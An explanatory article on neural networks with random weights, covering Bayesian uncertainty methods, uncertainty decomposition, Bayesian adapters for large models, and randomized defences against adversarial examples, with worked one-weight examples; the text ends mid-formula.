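# Random weights in neural networks: uncertainty, resistance to attack, and provable robustness

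## What it means to make a network's weights random

A random-weight network is a neural network whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution instead of being fixed numbers. People who build such networks hope to make predictions more reliable in different ways. Some want each prediction to come with an accurate measure of its uncertainty. Others want to make it harder for attackers to alter inputs to cause mistakes, since the network they are attacking can change from one query to the next. A third group wants noise because certain kinds of it allow a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the prediction. Sceptics argue that fixed weights can achieve most of these goals.

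### Networks, weights and scores

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The results, called activations, go on to the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A formula called softmax usually turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they look like probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples.

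An ordinary network computes f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ is the full list of weights, which is fixed after training. A random-weight network draws θ from a distribution, written θ ~ p(θ), so the same input can get different scores on different draws. Some of the weights can stay fixed. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that networks with only some random weights usually did better than versions with all weights random.

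Almost every network starts training from random weights, but that alone does not make its predictions random. A deep ensemble, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) describes it, is a set of networks that start from different random weights, train separately and then pool their outputs. All the randomness is in the training, so a finished ensemble always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, instead trained a network in the usual way and then added a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) to its weights at each query.

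The same trained networks can serve either purpose. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, compare two ways of using M trained classifiers, only the second of which is unpredictable. The first adds up the scores of all M and picks the class with the highest total. The second picks a single classifier at random for each query and returns its answer, which takes one network run instead of M.

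### One draw, or the average of many

A network with a single weight θ illustrates the difference between fixed and random weights. The network takes a positive number x and returns class A if θx is greater than 1 and class B otherwise. If θ is fixed at 1, the network returns A for every x above 1. If θ is instead drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, the probability that a single draw returns A is Φ(4(1 − 1/x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

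| Input x | Answer with the weight fixed at 1 | Chance of A from one draw | Chance of A from a majority of 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | B | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 1.01 | A | 52% | 56% |
| 1.25 | A | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | A | 98% | over 99.9% |

A single-draw prediction is the answer that one random draw gives. At x = 1.25 it is A about four times in five, but nobody can know in advance which queries will return a different answer. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can keep repeating the query. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) quantify this weakness in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*: if each answer is right with probability p, then N answers in a row are all right with probability p^N. For x = 1.25 and ten queries, that is about 9%.

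An averaged prediction is the answer given by the mean output, or by a majority vote, over many draws of the weights. In the table, 25 draws make A almost certain at x = 1.25. As the number of draws grows, the chance of A approaches 0 or 1 at every input except the boundary, so in the limit the averaged prediction is a fixed function of x.

Averaging over random draws of the weight still smooths the output. With the weight fixed at 1, the output for A jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes the boundary, while the average over draws rises gradually, from 48% at x = 0.99 to 52% at x = 1.01. In this example the majority vote has the same boundary as the fixed weight, so the smoothing shows only in the averaged output. In a network with many weights, the boundary will generally move as well.

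(Averaging outputs and counting votes can disagree, incidentally. If three draws give class A probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01 against a single rival, A wins the vote two to one, but its mean probability is only 0.34.)

In symbols, the averaged output is the expectation E[f(x, θ)] over θ ~ p(θ). Nobody can compute this exactly for a real network, so one draws θ₁, …, θₜ from p(θ) and takes the mean of f(x, θ₁), …, f(x, θₜ). The difference between this mean and the expectation, called the Monte Carlo error, shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for estimating uncertainty, uses 100 draws per prediction in its benchmark.

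The number of draws needed depends on the input. At x = 1.01 in the example, the majority is A with 97.5% probability only after nearly 4,000 draws. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, found similar variation in a real image classifier. They gave random weights to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used the average of 1,000 draws as the reference. On 1,000 test images, 30 draws picked the reference class 98.4% of the time, and 136 draws picked it 99.8% of the time. They also tried a rule that stops drawing once the leading class is statistically clear, checking at set intervals up to a cap of 200 draws. Under this rule, half the images used 24 draws or fewer, while a quarter used at least 183.

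Much of the dispute over random weights concerns the difference between these two kinds of prediction. If random weights resist attack because the network's answer is unpredictable, averaging should remove the resistance. If the resistance comes from smoothing, a fixed function can have the same benefit.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, varied the number of draws per prediction from 1 to 100 in six networks with different kinds of randomness. More draws helped a little on unaltered images. For example, a Bayesian network for pictures of clothing went from 83.0% to 85.2% correct. Under attack, the number of draws hardly mattered. The same network went from 35.8% to 36.5%, and across all six the change ranged from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about three. Averaging over more draws did not remove these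 networks' resistance to the attack, although the attack was weak because it took only a single step.

Lucas and colleagues went further and removed the randomness from a classifier that votes over noisy copies of each image, fixing the random seed so that it used the same noise every time. Against a stronger, multi-step attack, the random and fixed versions became equally robust at around five noisy copies per prediction. This suggests that the resistance comes from the averaging, at least for this defence. A proof in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) points the same way. If one draws the randomness in advance and keeps it fixed, a majority vote over enough draws very probably gives a deterministic classifier whose error under attack is close to that of the random original.

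### Where the noise goes

A network can be made random through its weights, its inputs or its activations. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) treats several options within one framework. A weight-noise classifier adds random noise z to fixed weights w₀, so it uses w₀ + z. An input-noise classifier leaves the weights unchanged and feeds the network x + η, with η random. Other methods disturb the activations, as dropout does by switching off randomly chosen units. The notation f(x, θ) covers all of these if θ stands for whatever is random, which is how Däubener and Fischer define their "stochastic classifiers".

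These options have different effects. In the one-weight network, noise on the weight shifts the product θx by an amount that grows with x. A standard deviation of 0.25 on the weight becomes 0.2 on the product at x = 0.8 and 0.5 at x = 2. If the noise is on the input instead, with the weight held at 1, the product has a standard deviation of 0.25 at every x. So at x = 2 weight noise still produces B on about 2% of draws, while input noise of the same size almost never does. In a deep network the effect of a disturbed weight depends on every later layer and is much harder to trace. Input noise has the advantage of acting on the same numbers that an attacker alters, so the two can be compared directly, and randomised smoothing, the best-known proof of robustness, relies on it. Noise on activations is an intermediate case, because the activations of one layer are the inputs to the rest of the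 network.

Some noise is unavoidable because it comes from the hardware. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, studies analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as electric charge or light and so add errors to every calculation. Designers usually train networks to tolerate these errors, but Klein also describes a photonic prototype that uses fluctuations in light as its source of random draws.

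### Three meanings of "reliable"

**Honest uncertainty** means that the confidence attached to a prediction matches how often such predictions are right, and that it drops when the network has little evidence for its prediction. Klein points out that softmax outputs are uncalibrated scores, not true probabilities, and that networks often give very confident wrong answers on inputs unlike their training data. Random weights offer a possible remedy, because the draws can disagree. At x = 1.01 the fixed weight simply returns A, whereas the random weight splits 52 to 48. The split is informative only if the spread of the weights is right, and the spread of 0.25 in the example is arbitrary. In a Bayesian neural network, the spread is meant to come from the posterior, which is a prior distribution over the weights updated on the training data.

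**Resistance to attack** concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, within a stated size limit, to make the network misclassify them. Two common measures of the alteration's size are the ℓ2 norm, which is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting each of them by 8/255 of the full brightness range, a standard limit, gives a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.7.

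What the attacker knows also matters. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues make one exception for random-weight networks. The attacker knows the distribution of the weights and can query the network without limit, but cannot see or influence the draw that decides the answer.

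Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that when each prediction uses a single draw of the weights, the same altered input may fool one draw and not another, so there is no fixed set of adversarial examples. The usual solution is to let the attacker choose the change that makes an error most probable, then count the remaining probability of a correct answer.

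Whether a single draw or the averaged prediction looks more robust depends on the size of the attack. In the one-weight network, suppose A is the true class at x = 1.25 and the attacker can shift x by up to 0.2. The worst case is x = 1.05, where a single draw is right 58% of the time and the averaged prediction is always right. If the attacker can shift x by up to 0.3, the worst case is x = 0.95, where a single draw is right 42% of the time and the averaged prediction is always wrong.

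A robust accuracy figure is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. NIST describes a history of defences that withstood weak attacks in their original publications and then failed against stronger ones.

A **certificate** is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction on a given input, so it covers any attack within that size, including ones not yet invented. The largest size for which the proof holds is the certified radius for that input.

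One simple way to obtain a radius uses the margin and the Lipschitz constant. The margin is the gap between the two highest class scores. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If every class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, an input change of size r can raise one score by at most Lr and lower another by the same amount, so the prediction cannot change if r is smaller than the margin divided by 2L.

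In the one-weight network, the score is the averaged output. Its Lipschitz constant over positive inputs is about 1.8. At x = 2, the averaged scores are 0.977 for A and 0.023 for B, a margin of 0.95, which gives a certified radius of about 0.27. The boundary is actually 1.0 away, so the certificate is correct but very conservative. For a real network, the averaged scores are Monte Carlo estimates, so a sound certificate must also account for their error.

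Besides averaging, a designer can keep the Lipschitz constant low by building layers that cannot magnify changes in their input. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines the two ideas. It starts from a deterministic architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, adds two forms of internal randomness, keeps the whole network's constant at or below 2, and derives an ℓ2 certificate from the margin.

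A wrong prediction can also have a certificate, because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Suppose the test set contains only x = 1.25 and x = 2, whose true class is A. Their certified radii are 0.16 and 0.27, so certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2 is 50%. But no attack of size 0.2 changes the averaged prediction on either input, so robust accuracy at that size is 100%.

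## First view: random weights represent what the data leave undecided

In the one-weight network of the previous section, the spread of the weight was arbitrary. In the Bayesian view, the spread should cover the values that the training data leave undecided, and it should shrink as more data rule some of them out.

### Predicting with every plausible weight

Suppose the one-weight network has two training examples, x = 0.5 with label B and x = 2 with label A. The network returns A when θx > 1, so the first example requires θ ≤ 2 and the second requires θ > 0.5. Every weight in that range fits the data. Ordinary training picks one of them, say 1.25, and the network then returns A at x = 1. Its output doesn't show that weights between 0.5 and 1 fit the data equally well and would return B.

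A Bayesian keeps all the weights that fit the data. If every weight between 0 and 4 seemed equally likely before the first two examples, every weight between 0.5 and 2 is equally likely after them. Two thirds of that range lies above 1, so the prediction at x = 1 is A with probability 67%. A third example, x = 1.25 with label A, rules out weights of 0.8 and below and raises that probability to 83%.

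*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that data usually underspecify real networks, so many different weight settings perform well and amount to different explanations of the data. The paper proposes using all these settings, "weighted by their posterior probabilities", instead of choosing one. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) adds that the settings must give different functions, because averaging nearly identical functions gains nothing.

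In symbols, p(θ) is the prior, D is the training data, and the likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. The prediction for a new input x averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

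This is the averaged prediction of the previous section, with the posterior as the distribution of the weights.

As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux*, the standard classification loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior (up to a constant). Ordinary training minimises their sum, so it finds a peak of the posterior, but it doesn't measure how wide that peak is or whether there are others.

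Both Z and the predictive average are hard to compute because they are integrals over all the weights, often millions of them, and neither has a closed form. Several methods approximate these integrals, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the posterior's shape.

### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can draw from the posterior without knowing Z. They move through the space of weights in random steps, chosen so that in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves by imitating physics. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) describes a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is θ, and the height U(θ) is minus the logarithm of the posterior density. For a neural network, U(θ) is the training loss up to a constant,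 so better weights lie lower on the surface.

One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum from a Gaussian distribution, which gives the puck a push.
2. Simulate the slide in small "leapfrog" steps. Each step adjusts the momentum by half a step according to the slope, moves the weights by a full step, and then adjusts the momentum by another half step.
3. Compare the total energy H (height plus kinetic energy) at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)); otherwise stay at the old ones.

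An exact simulation of the motion would conserve energy, so every proposal would be accepted. The third step corrects for the small errors in the simulation. HMC assumes only that the posterior has a density with usable gradients, and its draws approach exact posterior samples as the chain grows longer.

HMC takes a very large amount of computation, because every leapfrog step needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on modern image and text classifiers by spreading the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Larger steps would reduce the computation but make the simulation less accurate. On an image classifier, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at a step size of 0.00001 to 12.5% at 0.0005. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a total slide length of π/2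 times the prior's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.2 and the step size is 0.00001, one draw takes about 31,000 passes over the training data, while ordinary training typically takes a few hundred in total.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore present HMC as a tool for studying the posterior, not as a practical method. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Related methods that need less computation, such as stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, compute each gradient on a small batch of data and add noise to it. They usually also skip the acceptance test, so their draws are biased at any realistic step size.

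### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One chooses a simple family of distributions q(θ) and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give every weight its own independent Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, an assumption known as mean-field. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, which is zero only if the two distributions coincide. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives:

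KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ) − log p(D | θ)] + log Z

The troublesome Z is now a separate term that does not depend on q, so the optimisation can ignore it. What remains is the objective:

F = KL(q ‖ p(θ)) − E_q[log p(D | θ)]

The second term rewards fitting the data. Training on it alone would usually shrink every σ towards zero around the best weights found. The first term, which Blundell and colleagues call the complexity cost, prevents this by penalising distance from the prior.

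Gradient descent on F requires calculating how a random weight θ changes with μ and σ. To make this possible, each training step draws a fresh ε for every weight from a standard normal distribution, independently of μ and σ, and sets θ = μ + σε. If μ = 1, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.8, then θ = 1.2, and raising σ by 0.1 raises θ by 0.08. So if ordinary backpropagation gives a gradient g for θ, the gradient is g for μ and 0.8g for σ, plus the direct effect of μ and σ on the complexity cost. To keep σ positive, the algorithm trains a number ρ and uses σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).

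This doubles the number of trained parameters. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) also note in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that variational methods are hard to train on larger architectures.

The mean-field assumption has a less obvious drawback. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights fairly well but their difference poorly, so that in a Gaussian posterior each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The closest pair of independent Gaussians has standard deviations of only 0.44, which gives the difference a variance of 0.38 instead of the true 3.8. The approximation therefore understates the variance of the difference, which the data constrain least, by a factor of ten, and overstates the variance of the sum by a factor of about two.

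Dropout gives a variational approximation that takes less computation. Many networks are already trained with dropout, which switches off random units to discourage the network from relying too much on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off for prediction, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposes leaving it on, running the network T times and averaging the results. Switching off a unit sets a column of the next weight matrix to zero, so each run draws its weights from a distribution in which each column takes either its learned values or zero. The paper shows that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts probabilities on functions directly.

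One of their tests used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the data, a network with dropout turned off predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the value was still implausible, but results varied widely across repeated runs.

The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, and the T runs can go in parallel. But the designer sets part of the uncertainty by hand. When the network predicts a number, Gal and Ghahramani add 1/τ to the variance across runs, where τ = pl²/(2Nλ) and N is the number of training examples. The designer chooses the probability p of keeping a unit, the prior length-scale l and the weight decay λ. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns the dropout probabilities during training.

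### Building on a trained network

The Laplace approximation starts after ordinary training has found the peak of the posterior. The slope there is zero, so the simplest description of the loss nearby is its curvature. For a single weight with its peak at 1 and a curvature of 16, the loss is approximately a constant plus ½ · 16 · (θ − 1)². Taking exp(−loss) gives a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√16 = 0.25, the same distribution as in the previous section. The loss is a sum over training examples, so four times the data gives roughly four times the curvature and half the standard deviation.

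With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and the covariance of the Gaussian is its inverse:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ̂, H⁻¹), where θ̂ is the trained weights and H is the Hessian of the loss at θ̂

The matrix is too big to compute in full. A single layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its Hessian has about 69 billion entries. Daxberger and colleagues describe several shortcuts. One keeps only the diagonal, which ignores all correlations between weights. Another, KFAC, approximates each layer's block as a product of two small matrices. In this example each is 512 by 512, so about half a million entries replace the 69 billion. A third applies the approximation only to the last layer and keeps all other weights fixed. This is the default in their software.

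Since the method needs only the trained weights and some data, it works on networks that someone else has trained. *laplax* (2025), a more recent package, automates this conversion for networks written in the JAX framework. The method's main assumption is that a single Gaussian around one peak describes the posterior well enough. Daxberger and colleagues warn that weights sampled from this Gaussian can give poor predictions when the Hessian is approximate. A common alternative treats the outputs as linear in the weights near θ̂. The outputs then follow a Gaussian with mean f(x, θ̂) and covariance JᵀH⁻¹J, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For the product θx in the one-weight network, J is x and the standard deviation is 0.25x, as before.

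Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), the method of Maddox and colleagues, estimates the spread of the weights from the training path, without computing the Hessian. Starting from trained weights, it continues gradient descent with a high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around a region of low loss instead of converging. It then fits a Gaussian to the weights saved along the path. If a weight takes the values 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 at four checkpoints, its mean is 1.0. Its variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, 1.025 − 1 = 0.025, so its standard deviation is about 0.16.

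To capture correlations as well, SWAG keeps the last K checkpoints' deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D̂. A new draw of the weights is:

θ = θ̄ + (1/√2) · s · z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) · D̂z₂

Here θ̄ is the mean of the path, s contains each weight's standard deviation, and z₁ and z₂ are standard normal noise. The factor of √2 is there because both noise terms include the variance of the weights. The method adds little computation to training, but it stores K + 2 copies of the weights.

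The method's weak point is its assumption that the path's wandering traces the shape of the posterior. Maddox and colleagues concede that the theory that inspired the method relies on conditions that deep networks violate. They defend the method with experiments, in which they found the posterior to be approximately Gaussian in the directions the path explored.

Apart from HMC, each of these methods, in its usual form, describes the posterior around one solution. A later section discusses how much this affects the accuracy of the uncertainty. Most of these methods also have to run the network T times to make a prediction from T draws of the weights. Klein studies a way to avoid these repeated runs in variational networks by assuming that the activations are Gaussian too and passing their means and variances through the layers in a single run.

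### Separating doubt about the model from noise in the data

An averaged probability of 50% can arise in two ways. Every draw of the weights may give 50% because the image is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or half the draws may give class A a probability near 100% and the other half may do the same for class B, because the training data don't determine which is right. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only one of the two that more training data would reduce.

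The usual way to separate them uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Write p_θ(k) for the probability that one draw of the weights gives to class k, and p̄(k) for its average over draws. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(k) log₂ p̄(k)

The p̄(k) in front of the logarithm is itself an average over draws, so the averaging can move to the outside:

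H(p̄) = E[−Σ p_θ(k) log₂ p̄(k)]

Splitting log₂ p̄(k) into log₂ p_θ(k) − log₂(p_θ(k)/p̄(k)) then gives two terms:

H(p̄) = E[−Σ p_θ(k) log₂ p_θ(k)] + E[Σ p_θ(k) log₂(p_θ(k)/p̄(k))]

The first term is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty of a single draw and serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the average KL divergence between each draw and the mean of all draws, so it is zero exactly when the draws agree. It is also the mutual information between the label and the weights, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains as the amount by which knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label.

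With two equally likely draws and two classes, the split looks like this:

| Chance of A in the two draws | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The second and third rows have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty, but about half the uncertainty in the third row is epistemic. In the last row, the draws give different estimates of how noisy the data are. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, also distinguishes this case. In the one-weight network, each value of the weight gives a definite answer, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. At x = 1, it falls from 0.92 bits to 0.65 when the third training example is added.

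This measure of epistemic uncertainty depends on differences between the predictions of different draws, so it is always zero for a prediction from a single draw or from a single network with fixed weights.

For predictions of a number, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) similarly splits the variance. If one draw predicts 10 and another 14, each with a noise variance of 1, the total variance is 5, of which 1 is aleatoric and 4 is epistemic. These measures are standard, but in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) find inconsistencies in the entropy version and question whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total.

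### Declining to answer

The most direct use of an uncertainty estimate is selective prediction, in which the network answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that uses a network to sort letters by postcode and passes those with high uncertainty to a person.

Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 inputs right, and the 20 it is least certain about include 8 of its 10 errors. If it declines those 20, it gets 78 of the remaining 80 right, or 97.5%. A lower uncertainty threshold would remove more errors but leave more inputs for people to handle. Researchers therefore usually measure accuracy across a range of thresholds, as Feng and colleagues do.

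The choice of measure affects which inputs the network declines. Feng and colleagues use total entropy. In the table above, a threshold of 0.8 bits on total entropy would reject every row but the first. A threshold of 0.3 bits on the epistemic part would reject only the pair 0.9 and 0.1, so the network would still answer an input for which every draw gives 50%. The epistemic part is therefore better for spotting unfamiliar inputs or choosing new training examples, while total entropy is better for avoiding mistakes. A network with fixed weights can also decline inputs based on its softmax entropy, but it has no separate measure of uncertainty about the model.

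### Random weights in large models

A language model can have billions of weights. Storing even one extra number per weight would double its size, and using ten draws of all the weights would take ten full runs per prediction. Recent work therefore makes only a small part of the model random.

The most common place for random weights is the adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W₀, and the inner dimension r that they share is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) writes the Bayesian version as the same predictive average as before, except that W₀ stays fixed and the posterior covers only A, B or both, given the fine-tuning data. This posterior represents uncertainty about what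 the model learned in fine-tuning, but treats everything from its original training as certain.

Most of the approximations above have an adapter version. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes several in its comparisons, among them dropout, a Laplace approximation around trained adapters, and BLoB, which uses variational inference to fit independent means and variances to A and keeps B fixed. The paper uses 10 draws per prediction by default.

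*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both matrices random and passes a Gaussian through a normalising flow, a learned transformation that lets the posterior take non-Gaussian shapes. *BaLoRA* (2026) randomises only A, with noise that grows with the size of each weight and depends on the input. Its mean output equals that of an ordinary adapter, so a user who wants only the mean can merge the adapter into W₀ and run the model once.

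*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two other designs that save further work. ScalaBL learns a distribution in a space of r dimensions and maps each draw through the adapter's matrices. Training-Free Bayesianization puts Gaussian noise around a finished adapter and searches for an acceptable noise level without further training. These methods generally fix the rank in advance, whereas *BaRA* (2026) lets it vary with the input.

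A second option is to randomise only the last layer. The rest of the network turns the input into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies these by its weights to get the class scores. If the weights for one class are Gaussian with mean w̄ and covariance S, the score is exactly Gaussian, with mean w̄ᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) explains that one run of the network is enough to compute both. Converting the scores into class probabilities may still take sampling, but this takes little computation because the earlier layers are not run again. For this method, *probly* draws 100 samples of the scores alone.

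*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) applies this approach to language models by combining a random last layer with adapters that tune the features. Last-layer methods are limited because they treat the features as certain. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) that this makes them underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They increase the variance using information about how the outputs depend on the earlier weights.

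The third place is specific to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) describes how a small router selects the experts. The router compares the token's internal representation with a learned vector for each expert, turns the resulting scores into probabilities with softmax, and activates the experts with the highest probabilities. If two experts score 2.0 and 1.9 and only one can run, the router always picks the first, though a tiny change in the input could reverse the order. If independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to each score, the router picks the first 56% of the time, so repeated draws show that the choice was close.

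Li compares three places for the randomness: the router's weights, the scores, and the final selection, where the network learns for each input how random the choice should be. *Variational Routing* (2026) develops the last two. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats the choice of expert as an unknown quantity with its own learned posterior, using less than 0.5% more parameters in the router. Randomness in the scores or the selection is less closely connected to the original Bayesian argument, because it describes doubt about one token's route and not about the weights. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to that argument, since it leaves the router unchanged and applies a Bayesian treatment to the existing expert layers of a trained model.

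## Second view: random weights deny an attacker a fixed target

Unlike Bayesians, people who design defences against attack want random weights so that the attacker can't know exactly which network will classify the altered input. The spread of the weights only has to be large enough to disrupt attacks and small enough to preserve ordinary predictions. It doesn't have to match any posterior.

### How attackers use the gradient

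Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights. Most attackers instead compute the gradient with respect to the input and change the input to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This shifts every number in the input by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls the input back whenever the total change exceeds the limit.

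Both methods need the network's weights. If the network draws new weights for each query, the attacker computes the gradient on one draw, but the network classifies the result with another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights had different weak spots, and that changes in a random direction very rarely fooled a network. An attack computed on one draw might therefore do little more than random noise against another.

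### Two tests that disagree

In 2018, two groups added Gaussian noise to the weights of networks already trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reached opposite conclusions.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest change that makes the network return a class the attacker chose. The network classified none of the altered images correctly without noise, but 69.7% of them correctly with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on its weights. The noise barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 84.0% to 83.3%.

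Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) report a similar test in an appendix to *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They tried several noise levels and found no significant gain in robustness. More noise only lowered the accuracy under attack.

The attackers in these tests knew different amounts about the defence. Zhou and colleagues computed their attack on the network without its defensive noise. Dhillon and colleagues let the attacker sample gradients from the noisy network and follow their average.

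The attackers also changed the images by different amounts. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, so even a tiny shift in the boundary can put the image back on the correct side. Dhillon and colleagues' attacker always changed the image by the full amount permitted.

In the one-weight network, an attacker can remove most of the noise's protection by changing the input slightly more. Suppose the weight is 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and A is the true class at x = 1.25. If the attacker ignores the noise and stops just past the boundary, at x = 0.999, the network still answers A on 46% of draws of the weight. If the attacker continues to x = 0.97, a 12% larger change, it answers A on only 0.1% of draws.

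Zhou and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Their attack has a "confidence" setting that controls how far it pushes the image past the boundary. Raising it from 0 to 5 made the average change to the image 54% larger and cut the noisy network's accuracy from 69.7% to 8.9%, even though the attacker still ignored the noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 66.3% to zero. Noise on a single network's weights thus protected it mainly against attacks that had barely succeeded.

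They also report gains against PGD. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, the noisy network classified 77.5% of images correctly, compared with 43.5% for the noise-free one. But this attack took only ten steps and seems to have been weak. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) used 100 steps and a limit of 0.031, and its undefended CIFAR-10 network got every image wrong.

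### When an attack misses its target

Däubener and Fischer describe geometrically how an attack computed on one set of draws can fail on another. They first assume that the class scores change linearly with the input. For the draws that make the prediction, let m be the margin between the true class and a rival, and let g be the gradient of that margin. The attacker adds a change δ, computed on other draws. If α is the angle between δ and the direction in which the margin falls fastest, the new margin is:

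m − ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos α

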